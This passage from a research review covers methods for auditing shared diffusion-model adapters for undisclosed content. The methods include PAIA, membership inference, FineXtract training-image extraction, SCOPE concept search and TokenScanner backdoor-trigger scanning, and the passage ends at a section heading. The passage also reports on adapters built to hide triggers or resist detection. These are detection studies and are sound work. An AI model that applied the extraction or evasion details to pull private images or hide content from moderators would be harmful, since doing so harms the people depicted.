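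More than 5,000 banned models reappeared on Hugging Face under uninformative names, the only large count of deliberately concealed adapters in the evidence reviewed here. They could be counted only because the same files had once been openly labelled on Civitai, so the count would miss an adapter whose content was hidden from its first upload. The figure is a minimum for one host in 2025 and does not show what share of adapters are concealed.

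No one therefore knows what share of adapters contains undisclosed content, how much of it uploaders hid on purpose, or whether hiding it has become more common since hosts tightened their rules.

### How a sampling study could measure it

A useful study would start with a random sample from a host's complete list of uploads, including files with no description and files the host has since removed. Selecting adapters by tag or popularity would repeat the sampling problem in the existing studies. The researchers would save each adapter's page at the time of upload, because uploaders can change it later.

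They would then examine each adapter without seeing its page, record what it can produce, and only afterwards compare that record with the page. Qiu and colleagues' method could do part of this work, because it searches for an adapter's main subject without being told what to look for. However, they tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor, and base models vary a lot between hosts. Yuan and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base model for adapters on Civitai. In the sample that Africa and colleagues collected, 68.7% of adapters with a known base model used FLUX, 18.5% used SDXL and 4.0% used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a method limited to the last two would cover less than a quarter of them.

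The method is also designed to find one dominant subject, so a file with several would need more searches. For content that is illegal to generate, the study would need a test that produces no images, such as the weight-based screen that Africa and colleagues propose.

Any examination will miss some content. To find out how much, the researchers could mix in adapters that they had trained themselves on harmless but unlisted subjects, without telling the examiners which ones these were. The share of these subjects that the examiners find is the sensitivity, s. If human reviewers check every apparent discovery and remove the false ones, the true share of adapters with undisclosed content is approximately

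p = c / s

where c is the share of sampled adapters with a confirmed discovery. For example, suppose reviewers confirm undisclosed content in 48 of 6,000 adapters, so c is 0.8%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the estimate is 1.0%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. If the sensitivity is really only 40%, because uploaders hide content better than the researchers did in their own test adapters, the true share is about 2.0%. An error in the sensitivity can therefore matter more than the size of the sample.

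If examiners found no undisclosed content in 3,000 randomly chosen adapters, the share with undisclosed content that they could reliably detect would probably be below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a catalogue the size of Civitai's at the end of 2024, 0.1% would be about 220 adapters.

The sample would have to account for the few people who upload a great deal. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 2,804 users had published the 34,439 "Celebrity" models and that one user had published 975. Adapters by the same person are likely to have similar descriptions, so 100 files from one uploader provide less information than 100 files from different people.

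Downloads are even more uneven. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for almost 10% of the downloads. A host could have very few adapters with undisclosed content and still distribute them to many people, so a study should report both their share of all adapters and their share of downloads.

Telling concealment from carelessness would take evidence from outside the weights, because an adapter that can produce a person's face behaves the same way whether the uploader forgot to mention it or left it out on purpose. Reviewers could check whether the file was described accurately elsewhere, whether someone had edited its training record, and whether the uploader's other files had similar omissions. Many cases would remain undecided, so the study would need a category for them instead of counting every omission as deliberate.

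## How can an auditor test for content it already suspects?

Checking an adapter for a particular person or character is easier than finding everything it contains. An auditor, who may be a host's moderator, a researcher or someone acting for the person depicted, often starts with a name. For example, a host may receive a complaint that a file called "Test model" depicts a certain actress.

### Prompting the model and checking the pictures

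The most direct test is generative evaluation. The auditor loads the adapter, tries prompts that might bring out the suspected content, and judges the resulting pictures by eye or with an image classifier. A positive result is easy to explain because anyone can look at the picture. However, Yuan and colleagues describe three weaknesses: the auditor may not know the trigger word, classifiers often misjudge generated images, and the process takes a lot of computing.

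They measured all three on adapters each trained on one celebrity. The table compares six versions of generative evaluation with their own method, PAIA. The reported percentages correspond to 50 tests for the right celebrity and 50 for a wrong one. CLIP is a general model that scores how well an image matches a text.

| How the test chose prompts | What judged the pictures | Correct detections (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Time per concept |
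|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of real photographs | Trained classifier | 3 | 0 | 53% | 75 s |
| Captions of real photographs | CLIP | 16 | 9 | 57% | 76 s |
| Adversarial search | Trained classifier | 46 | 38 | 58% | 2,010 s |
| Adversarial search | CLIP | 49 | 48 | 51% | 1,560 s |
| Search for matching prompts (PEZ) | Trained classifier | 38 | 13 | 75% | 1,162 s |
| Search for matching prompts (PEZ) | CLIP | 40 | 31 | 59% | 933 s |
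| PAIA | No pictures generated | 47 | 5 | 92% | 54 s, or 483 s for the first concept |

The first row shows how much the result depends on the prompt. When the test used software-written descriptions of photographs of the celebrity, in ordinary words, as prompts, the classifier recognised the celebrity in pictures from only 3 of the 50 adapters. Automated searches for better prompts found many more, but took 15 to 34 minutes per concept and caused many false alarms.

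Yuan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the classifiers, which were trained on real photographs and are less reliable on generated ones, especially when the prompt is unnatural. Even on real photographs of celebrities, their trained classifier was right only about 89% of the time. The base model may also cause false alarms. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was originally trained on images of many famous people, so a well-chosen prompt could produce a celebrity the adapter was never trained on. An auditor can check for this by running the same prompt without the adapter.

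### How PAIA compares errors instead of pictures

PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing) is a form of activation probing, which judges an adapter from the model's internal responses without producing a finished picture. The auditor supplies reference images of the suspected person or character; the timed tests used ten. The software adds noise to each image and has the network estimate that noise, as in training, once with the base model alone and once with the adapter loaded.

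An adapter trained on an actress should help the model estimate the noise in photographs of her. PAIA measures this with the calibrated error, the adapted model's squared error minus the base model's, averaged over the reference images:

L_ce(t) = mean [ ‖ε_W′(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ]

z_t is the latent of a reference image with noise added, t is the noise level, p is the prompt and ε is the added noise. W is the base model's weights, and W′ is the weights with the adapter loaded. For example, suppose the error on photographs of the actress is 0.20 for the base model and 0.17 for the adapted model. The calibrated error is then −0.03. If the errors on photographs of other people are 0.20 for the base model and 0.21 for the adapted model, their calibrated error is +0.01, so the adapter lowered the error for the actress but not for other people.

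The formula still contains a prompt, but the auditor does not know the trigger word. By default, PAIA uses a software-generated caption for each reference image. The caption may not closely match what the adapter's maker typed, so Yuan and colleagues looked for stages of denoising at which the prompt matters less.

The prompt enters through cross-attention, where each location in the picture spreads its attention over the tokens. If S is the list of one location's attention weights, the effect of a small change in the prompt on those weights depends on the matrix

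diag(S) − SSᵀ

When two tokens each receive half the attention, the entries of this matrix are 0.25 or −0.25, but with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 they shrink to about 0.01 or −0.01. Yuan and colleagues found that attention concentrates this way late in denoising, mostly on the marker that opens every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, that marker has the same encoding in every prompt, so a wrong caption does little harm at that stage.

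Unfortunately, the late steps are also less informative. They mainly settle texture and fine detail, while the early steps settle the structure that makes a person or character recognisable. PAIA therefore uses a different calculation for each half of the process, which Yuan and colleagues call the conditional calibrated error:

L_cce(t) = mean [ ‖ε_W″(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ] for t > T/2 (early steps)

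L_cce(t) = mean [ ‖ε_W′(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ] for t ≤ T/2 (late steps)

T is the highest noise level, where generation begins. W″ is the adapted model with its cross-attention layers reset to those of the base model. During the early steps, W″ and the base model therefore process the caption through identical layers, and a bad caption affects them similarly. The difference between them comes from the adapter's other changes, mainly in self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other. In most cases, resetting the cross-attention layers for the early steps worked better than keeping the adapter's changes to them throughout.

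This design makes the early steps uninformative for adapters that change only cross-attention. In those files, W″ is identical to W, so the early-step error is zero for every image and PAIA can use only the late steps.

The last stage is to decide how unusual an error has to be to count as evidence that the adapter has learned the suspected person. The auditor usually has too few images of the suspected content to set a reliable threshold, so PAIA uses irrelevant images, which show things the adapter is unlikely to have learned. It calculates their errors at several noise levels and trains an isolation forest on them. This algorithm repeatedly splits data at random and treats a point as an outlier if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. If the errors for the suspected person are outliers, PAIA reports that the adapter has learned that person. About 120 irrelevant images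 were enough. Accuracy on the celebrity adapters depended on the choice of algorithm. Two alternatives to the isolation forest reached 89% and 90%, but two others reached only 53% and 64%.

### How well PAIA works

Yuan and colleagues trained 320 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a controlled test, using 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters. PAIA was 92% accurate for both groups, while the best alternative was 75% accurate for celebrities and 79% for cartoon characters. Adapters with two or three concepts were about as easy to judge as those with one.

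A trigger word unrelated to an adapter's content, which a maker might choose to hide that content, gives little protection against PAIA. On the adapters with such triggers, PAIA scored 94% for celebrities and 92% for cartoon characters, while the best alternatives scored 82% and 85%. It found the content in all of these adapters, but it also raised false alarms in 12% of the celebrity tests where the content was absent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning memorises content more strongly when the trigger is unrelated. In support of this, the simple caption test also improved, from 53% to 75%, even though it had no information about the triggers.

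The researchers also tested each of 690 adapters from Civitai twice, once for the content it was known to have and once for something unrelated. The error counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Category | Adapters | Accuracy | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 12 | 9 |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 5 | 4 |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 5 | 11 |
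| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 11 | 15 |

These results are good evidence that PAIA works on popular, openly labelled adapters of people and characters. Yuan and colleagues chose the most downloaded files under each tag, so obscure or badly trained adapters may give different results. Many of the errors involved closely related content, such as two characters from the same film, which is a problem for an auditor who needs to know which of two similar-looking people an adapter depicts.

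The study left out style adapters and covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5. Few of the adapters that Africa and colleagues collected used that model. FLUX, the most common base model in their sample, processes the prompt and the picture together in joint attention layers, so PAIA would need a different way to reduce the prompt's influence there.

Yuan and colleagues also didn't test PAIA against uploaders who deliberately train an adapter to escape it. They expect that catching such uploaders would require different and probably more expensive methods. An auditor can't use PAIA to test for CSAM, because almost nobody may lawfully collect the reference images.

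### What a watch list would cost

A host might want to check every adapter against a watch list, a standing list of people and characters that uploaders may not depict. PAIA needs 54 seconds for each name once it has calculated the errors for the irrelevant images. Checking 100,000 adapters against 1,000 names would take

100,000 × 1,000 × 54 s = 5.4 billion seconds

or about 171 years on one machine like the one in the study. The irrelevant images add 429 seconds per adapter, which is only another 1.4 years in total. A thousand machines could finish in about two months.

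New uploads would keep arriving in the meantime. The 221,304 Civitai adapters that Wagner and Cetinic counted appeared over 26 months, an average of about 280 a day. Checking each one would take about 15 hours, so keeping up would require about 175 machines running constantly. A thousand names is also a short list, since Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people among the adapters on Civitai. Checking for all of them would bring the first calculation to about 1,400 machine-years.

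A host could avoid up to half the computation by calculating the base model's errors on a reference image once and storing them. These errors don't depend on the adapter, so the host could reuse them as long as it kept the noise and captions the same. Newer hardware would also help, but larger base models would offset some of the gain.

False alarms are harder to avoid. PAIA raised a false alarm for 9 of the 174 celebrity adapters on Civitai, or about 5%. At that rate, checking an average adapter against 1,000 names would produce about 50 wrong matches, and checking 100,000 adapters would produce about five million. The check also covers only concepts that someone specified beforehand, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

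PAIA is much better suited to following up a specific complaint. If an actress suspects 20 files, testing them all for her face would take less than three hours, and a person could review every match.

### Were these particular pictures used?

An artist or a photographed person may have the narrower question of whether someone trained the adapter on their pictures. PAIA cannot answer this, because an adapter trained on one photographer's portraits of an actress may also reduce the errors on another photographer's portraits of her.

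Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in a model's training set. Most methods rely on overfitting. Training reduces the error on the training images more than on new images of the same subject, and the difference tends to grow as training continues. To measure it fairly, the auditor needs comparison images that are similar to the disputed ones but were definitely not used in training.

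In *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,120 staff portraits from the Technical University of Denmark. They generated 2,500 portraits with this model and, for comparison, another 2,500 with a model trained on portraits from a different university, Aalborg. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier needed only generated pictures, not the suspect model's weights.

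When Holme and colleagues applied the classifier to real photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.86 at distinguishing the Danish technical university's training portraits from Aalborg portraits that were not used in training. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when both groups came from the technical university and only one had been in the training set. The classifier had apparently learned what portraits from one university have in common. The researchers conclude that the method can identify a dataset as a whole but not the individual photographs in it.

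Even the AUROC of 0.86 is partly an artefact. A classifier that had seen no pictures from the model under test still reached 0.66, because it had learned to recognise Aalborg portraits. A visible watermark on the training portraits raised the AUROC to almost 1.0, but a nearly invisible one made no difference. Watermarking cannot help an artist whose work has already been published without a watermark.

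Other tests examine the denoising network directly. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) introduces LoFIT, which tests an image together with its caption. If the model was trained on that pair, its noise estimate with the right caption is close to the best it can produce, so moving the estimate towards the one for a different caption would reduce the error less than it would for an unfamiliar pair. LoFIT had a higher AUROC than CLiD, an earlier test, with the same number of network runs. It also recognised training images earlier in fine-tuning than the methods it was compared with.

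LoFIT separates the two groups less well if the auditor has to use a generated caption instead of the original. An artist will rarely know what caption an adapter's maker wrote, although a host can sometimes read it in the file's training record. LoFIT also requires the auditor to run the network on noisy images of their choice. A host can do this with any adapter it stores, but a customer of an online image generator cannot if the service returns only finished pictures.

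Two further studies treat the problem as one of privacy. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) proposed its test as an auditing tool for artists and tried it on models from Civitai. That trial used shadow models, which the auditor trains to imitate the suspect model, so every new kind of model adds work. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) used traces of an image's content in the initial noise, and concluded that they pose a significant privacy risk in fine-tuned models.

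*RECOVER* (ICML 2026) tests whether a model was fine-tuned on a disputed image, and does not need the original base model. It runs the suspect model's denoising process in reverse to turn the image into noise, disturbs that noise, and then reconstructs the image from it. A model fine-tuned on the image can still rebuild it reliably because training taught it to denoise the image from many noise levels. The artist does not need to have marked the image beforehand.

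RECOVER performed better than existing methods across a wide range of scenarios. An artist cannot tell from that ranking how often the test would wrongly flag a model, which depends on the threshold and the comparison images. RECOVER's main advantage is smaller for adapters, since the auditor will normally have the base model. It is more useful for complete models whose makers do not disclose which model they started from.

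### Testing for an artist's style

An artist whose style someone has copied may not know which paintings were in the training set. Du, Zhu and colleagues tested an early method for this situation, StyleAuditor, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *WIP* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on works by 15 artists and held out works by 15 others for comparison, using 20 works per artist. For each artist, they trained a classifier on visual features such as edges, colours and textures. They then prompted the suspect model with the artist's name and captions of the artist's works, and averaged the classifier's scores for the resulting pictures. Like the test on staff portraits, this method needs only the model's output.

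StyleAuditor was right in 90% of cases, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. These figures imply that it missed about 19% of the artists whose work had been used. The false positive rate is uncertain because the test was small. With 15 unused artists and five repetitions, 1.3% corresponds to one wrong accusation in 75 tests. A positive result shows that the model's pictures resemble an artist's work, but a model trained on a close imitator might produce the same resemblance.

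### Getting training images back out

The most persuasive evidence that someone fine-tuned a model on a photograph would be a near-copy of the photograph generated by that model. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) introduces FineXtract, a method for recovering such copies from shared fine-tuned models.

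FineXtract treats fine-tuning as a partial move from the pictures the base model tends to make towards the training images. In symbols,

p_adapted(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

where q describes the training images and λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the model has moved. The method continues in the same direction. At each denoising step, it takes the difference between the two models' noise estimates and exaggerates it:

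ε_q = ε_adapted + (w − 1)(ε_adapted − ε_base), with w = 1/λ

For example, if λ is one third, w is 3. If the base model estimates 1.0 for one number in the latent and the adapted model estimates 1.2, FineXtract uses 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6. A related formula includes the training caption when the auditor has it. The software generates 50 pictures for each supposed training image, groups similar ones, and keeps the most typical picture from each group.

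According to the paper's summary, the method extracts about 20% of the training images in most cases. That figure depends on a loose definition of success and mostly reflects models with full fine-tuning. A copy-detection program scored the similarity between extracted images and training images. A score above 0.6 counted as a loose match, and a score above 0.7 counted as a strict match. The table gives the share of training images with a match.

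| Training images | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose | Full fine-tuning, strict | Full fine-tuning, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per artist | 1% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Objects, 4 to 6 images each | 4% | 18% | 25% | 45% |
| Models from Hugging Face | 2% | 11% | 13% | 38% |

The last row covers ten models whose makers had published their training images. At the 2% rate for LoRAs, an auditor who examined two LoRAs trained on 25 photographs each would recover about one of the 50. The real yield may be lower, because extraction became harder as the number of training images grew. Altering the images during training also reduced extraction, but it made the pictures the model generated much worse.

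FineXtract requires the adapter and the base model. By default, Wu and colleagues assume that the auditor also knows the training caption, although they were able to partly reconstruct captions from the changed weights. Generating one picture took 3.6 seconds on a data-centre processor, so extracting 25 training images, which requires about 1,250 generated pictures, would take about 75 minutes. That is practical in a serious dispute but too slow for routine checks.

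A failed extraction is very weak evidence that an image was not used in training, since at least 96% of the LoRA training images in these tests produced no strict match. A successful extraction can be strong evidence that the image was used, but the auditor should rule out other explanations. The base model may already have memorised a famous picture, and running it without the adapter can help reveal this. A loose match to a studio portrait could also come from another photograph taken in the same session. The study measured how many known training images were recovered, but not how often an unused image would match an output by chance.

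*Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (2024) describes a second network trained to turn an adapter's weights into pictures, without the prompts or images the adapter's maker had used. The pictures showed the same people as the private training photographs. This supports a claim that an adapter depicts a certain person, but it does not prove that a particular photograph was in the training set.

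## How can an auditor find content that nobody has named?

A host that receives a file called "Test model" often has no complaint or name to go on. PAIA covers only content that an auditor thinks to ask about, so an auditor who doesn't think to check for a particular person won't find her. Qiu and colleagues try to find out what the maker mainly trained an adapter to produce, using only the adapter and its base model, without a trigger word or reference pictures.

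The dominant hidden concept is the main subject that the adapter learned. A successful search finds a carrier prompt, a string of words that makes the adapted model produce pictures of that concept. The prompt need not make sense or contain the trigger word.

### Three signs of an adapter's main subject

The weights do not record what the maker intended, so Qiu and colleagues look for three signs they can measure. A good carrier prompt should be coherent, giving similar pictures each time the model starts from new noise. A prompt for a banana does that in the base model too, so the pictures should also be distinctive, meaning that they differ from what the base model makes. Finally, the prompt should align with the adapter's leading input directions, the right singular vectors with the largest singular values. In symbols, the carrier prompt p* is the prompt p that maximises

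α · Coh(p) + β · Dist(p) + γ · Align(p)

where α, β and γ set how much each sign counts.

Alignment matters because fine-tuning can also change the pictures a model produces for unrelated words. With an adapter made for one dog, a word such as "devil" could also give pictures that are coherent and different from the base model's. Qiu and colleagues assume that the intended subject affects the leading directions most because it recurs throughout the training images. This fits the training arithmetic described earlier, in which whatever the images share accumulates with every step. The search can therefore miss content that is weaker than the main subject. If a file openly offers a strong drawing style and also contains one person's face, the search may return only the style.

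The largest changes in a customised model can reveal little about its main subject, as the word lists that Laria and colleagues published for DriftScope show. The lists cover 18 customised models, with five words for each. Only two lists name the subject ("book" and "dog"), though the list for the model customised on a person includes "woman" and "man". "Girl" is in five of the six lists for Stable Diffusion 3.5, including those for a lamp, a lighthouse and a car.

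Other tools for finding differences between models were built for easier cases. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompCon, which compares two separate image models. A vision-language model lists visual differences between their pictures, and a language model then describes the kind of prompt that causes each difference, tries new prompts and refines the description. CompCon found that the image model PixArt tends to add wet streets to prompts about loneliness. Ordinary prompts can reveal that habit, but a face tied to a rare trigger may not appear for any of the starting prompts, and CompCon would then have no difference to describe.

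VisDiff, from *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), has the same problem. It captions two fixed sets of pictures, uses a language model to propose differences from the captions, and ranks the proposals with CLIP. If neither set shows the face, no caption will mention it.

### Searching for words without making pictures

Qiu and colleagues' own method, SCOPE, first searches for prompts that align with the adapter, then generates pictures to check them. The search needs only the adapter's weights and the text encoder. It reads the layers whose input depends only on the prompt, which are the text encoder's layers and the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V.

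In each of these layers, SCOPE takes the two leading right singular vectors, v₁ and v₂. If h is a token's encoding, scaled to length one, the token's score is

g = (v₁ · h)² × (v₂ · h)²

Multiplying the two terms favours tokens that match both directions. A token with overlaps of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04, while one with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.05 scores only 0.8² × 0.05² = 0.0016.

Scoring single tokens would miss many names, because the text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments. SCOPE therefore builds words from fragments. It pairs the 30 best opening fragments from each part of the model with every possible ending, keeps the best pairs, and tries inserting a third fragment in the middle. It scores each result as a whole word, since two fragments can align much better together than separately.

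SCOPE chooses from these built words, ordinary vocabulary words and 3,000 common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts. It sorts the candidates by the part of the model that responds to them most: the text encoder, the first half of the denoising network or the second half. It keeps 30 words and 20 phrases for each part.

A full prompt has three entries from each part, nine in all. Even ignoring their order, there are about 7.5 trillion ways to choose them:

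(50 × 49 × 48 / 6)³ = 19,600³ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹²

SCOPE uses an evolutionary search because it can't try every possible prompt. It also can't just join the nine best entries, since neighbouring words change each other's encodings. The search starts from 48 prompts and repeatedly keeps the ones that align best, exchanges entries between them and swaps in new ones. SCOPE runs the whole search three times, for 100 generations each. It groups prompts that share most of their entries into one family, so that near-copies don't fill the shortlist.

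### Checking the shortlist with pictures

SCOPE then generates five pictures from each shortlisted prompt with the adapter and five without it. Both sets start from the same five noise patterns, so differences between the paired pictures come from the adapter rather than from chance. SCOPE drops a prompt if its pictures vary more with the adapter than without it. A fixed limit on variation would not work, because some subjects naturally vary more than others.

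The remaining prompts receive a score:

score = consensus + 0.5 × distinctiveness

Consensus is how closely a prompt's pictures resemble those from the other remaining prompts. Distinctiveness is how much the prompt's pictures differ from the base model's. Suppose one prompt has a consensus of 0.80 and a distinctiveness of 0.40, for a score of 1.00, while another has 0.50 and 0.60, for a score of 0.80. The second prompt's pictures differ more from the base model's, but it scores lower because they are less like the pictures from the other prompts.

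One test adapter had learned Chun-Li, a character from the Street Fighter video games, with "ChunLi" as its trigger. SCOPE's best prompt contained the made-up words "chunligirl" and "chunchunli", along with ordinary words such as "girl" and "portrait". For a watercolour adapter, SCOPE returned "watercolour" among words about forests, although the trigger used the American spelling. Both prompts would give a reviewer a readable clue as well as pictures. If an adapter had learned a private person's face with a meaningless trigger, the reviewer might see the same stranger in every picture without knowing who it was.

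Qiu and colleagues do not report how long a search takes. Their settings allow a shortlist of roughly 40 prompts, which would mean generating about 400 pictures per adapter. A host that received 280 adapters a day, the average on Civitai up to the end of 2024, would have to generate about 112,000 pictures daily. A large company could do this, but it would be expensive for a small host.

### How close the pictures came

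To score a carrier prompt, Qiu and colleagues generated ten pictures with it and compared them with ten reference pictures made using the real trigger. The search had no access to these references. CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, scaled to length one, so that pictures with similar content pointed in similar directions. If yᵢ is the direction of one picture and m is the average direction of the references, the cosine distance is

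distance = 1 − mean (yᵢ · m)

A picture pointing along m has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to it has a distance of 1. For example, if m = (1, 0), a picture at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2. Real scores stay above 0 even for a perfect prompt, because pictures of the same person differ in pose and background. Qiu and colleagues count anything up to 0.3 as a match.

The table gives the average distances for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable triggers. The invented people exist only in generated pictures. DPO-Diff-EPO is a prompt optimiser that Qiu and colleagues adapted to look for differences between the two models.

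| Method | Given pictures of the target? | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | No | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| PEZ | Yes | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | No | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| DriftScope | No | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| CompCon | No | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |
| DPO-Diff-EPO | No | 0.552 | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.509 |

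SCOPE came closer to the target than PEZ, even though PEZ had pictures of the target to work from. PEZ does not use the adapter. It searches for words that match the pictures in general, and in one example it recovered the anime look but not the character.

On SDXL, SCOPE's averages were slightly higher, at 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for invented people and 0.173 for anime characters. Styles were harder, at 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL. Some of that distance may come from the subjects in the pictures rather than the style. For example, a watercolour forest and a watercolour portrait share a style, but their CLIP embeddings also reflect their different subjects.

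These scores may slightly overstate SCOPE's performance, because SCOPE chose its best prompt using the same version of CLIP that Qiu and colleagues used for scoring. CLIP is also a general model, not a face recognition system, and the study did not test whether human moderators could recognise the subjects.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the pictures were specific to the right subject by asking about each adapter's true subject and one other subject. PEZ and PAIA received pictures of the subject being asked about, while SCOPE used the one prompt it had already found. SCOPE's precision and recall were both 0.98. The published rates for all three methods are consistent with a sample of 51 adapters, which gives the following errors.

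| Method | True subjects missed (of 51) | False matches (of 51) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 1 | 1 | 98.0% |
| PAIA | 0 | 5 | 95.1% |
| PEZ | 4 | 2 | 94.1% |

The differences amount to a handful of adapters, so the test does not establish that SCOPE is more accurate than PAIA. Qiu and colleagues also had to rebuild PAIA from its published description because its code was not available. The test used only one wrong subject per adapter, so it provides little evidence of how often SCOPE's pictures would wrongly match someone on a long list or a person who looks similar.

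### Which parts of SCOPE matter

Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the search.

| Version | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.114 |
| Without distinctiveness in the final score | 0.119 |
| Without words built from fragments | 0.122 |
| Without the coherence filter | 0.123 |
| Without the picture stage | 0.130 |
| Without consensus in the final score | 0.208 |
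| Without the weight-guided search | 0.393 |

SCOPE's performance depends mostly on its weight-guided search. When it tried randomly chosen words instead and checked their pictures as usual, its average rose to 0.393 (lower is better). Simply finding differences was about as useful as this guessing. VisDiff averaged 0.383, and the other three methods that received no pictures of the target did worse.

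Removing consensus worsened SCOPE's results more than removing the whole picture stage did. Without consensus, SCOPE chose the remaining prompt whose pictures differed most from the base model's, and that prompt was often the wrong one. This is good evidence for Qiu and colleagues' argument that the largest change need not be the intended one.

The picture stage improved the average only from 0.130 to 0.114, so a host could stop after the search and read the suggested words without generating anything. This would help with an adapter like the Chun-Li one, but not when the words mean nothing to the reader.

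### Meaningless triggers and makers who resist

Readable names help SCOPE because words related to the name also tend to align with the adapter. To measure this effect, Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same images and captions, except that one adapter's trigger was a name and the other's was a meaningless string.

| Base model and subject | Readable trigger | Meaningless trigger |
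|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, real people | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| SDXL, real people | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| SDXL, invented people | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| All pairs | 0.129 | 0.252 |

The average distance almost doubled but stayed below 0.3, except for invented people on SDXL. Individual adapters may still have failed the 0.3 threshold, but the study does not report how many did. The results for invented people may be the better guide to how SCOPE would handle private individuals, because the base model's training data probably included many pictures of each public figure but few or none of invented people or most private individuals.

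Qiu and colleagues also trained adapters to resist the search. Of these, 86.2% still produced their subject when prompted with the trigger, and SCOPE failed to reveal the subject in 4.0% of those. The percentages fit 25 working adapters out of 29, one of which escaped detection. With so few cases, the true escape rate could be as high as about 20%. The test also covered only one form of resistance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, by a maker who did not know SCOPE's exact settings. All the triggers were readable, so nobody has measured how often SCOPE fails when a maker combines resistance with a meaningless trigger.

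### Adapters that SCOPE does not cover

SCOPE looks for the dominant concept in an adapter rather than every concept in it, so the adapter may still contain undisclosed content when the search finds nothing. It searches only short English words and phrases in unaccented letters, so it would not try a name in Chinese or Cyrillic script. Qiu and colleagues tested it on adapters loaded separately, not on adapters merged into a complete model or stored at reduced precision.

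The tests covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, not FLUX, the most common base model in the sample that Africa and colleagues collected. Qiu and colleagues also trained 116 of the 164 adapters in the full benchmark themselves, all with a rank of 128, a rank that only 1.7% of adapters with a known rank had in the larger collection. About a fifth of the adapters whose modified layers Africa and colleagues could identify changed only feed-forward or projection layers, which SCOPE does not read in the denoising network. SCOPE may have nothing to analyze in such an adapter unless it also changes the text encoder.

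### Scanning the whole vocabulary for a hidden trigger

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, address the narrower problem of backdoors, in which an adapter behaves as advertised until a prompt contains a secret trigger. Their scanner tries every token in the text encoder's vocabulary, in four simple phrases such as "a photo of" followed by the token. For each cross-attention layer, it multiplies the sizes of the adapter's two responses:

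‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖

The token's score is the median over the layers and phrases. If the adapter changes the text encoder, the scanner also measures how far each token's encoding has moved. A trigger that occurs often in training should rank near the top, because its contribution to ΔW grows with each occurrence. The scan generates no pictures and takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

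To decide whether an adapter is suspicious, the scanner measures how concentrated the response is on a few tokens by dividing the total score of the top five tokens by that of the top twenty. The ratio would be 0.25 if all twenty scored the same, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five scored 10 each and the other fifteen scored 1 each. The scanner compares this ratio, and any large shift in the text encoder, with the values for known harmless adapters.

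Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 adapters they had backdoored using published attacks and on 840 popular public adapters they treated as harmless. It detected 96.6% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the public adapters. A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 5.2%, but detection fell to 84.3%. At 280 uploads a day, even the stricter threshold would flag about 15 harmless adapters daily.

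The ranking of tokens was more reliable than the decision to flag. Part of the trigger ranked first in 89.4% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five in 99.4%, so a moderator could type those five tokens and look at the pictures. Most fragments of a trigger, and many words similar to it, also activated the hidden behaviour. This supports Qiu and colleagues' view that an auditor doesn't need the exact trigger.

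The scanner also worked on two newer image models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, but Liu and Zhang tried only four triggers across two kinds of attack. For one of these triggers, the response spread over more than 900 neighbouring tokens, and the scanner detected it less well until they changed a setting. Someone who did not know about the backdoor would have had no reason to make that change.

TokenScanner would be less useful for the "Test model" files on Hugging Face. An adapter that depicts an actress and has an ordinary trigger and a false title contains no backdoor, so a low suspicion score would not mean that it was properly labelled. The token ranking might still reveal part of her name.

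## How can an adapter be assessed when generating its output is illegal?

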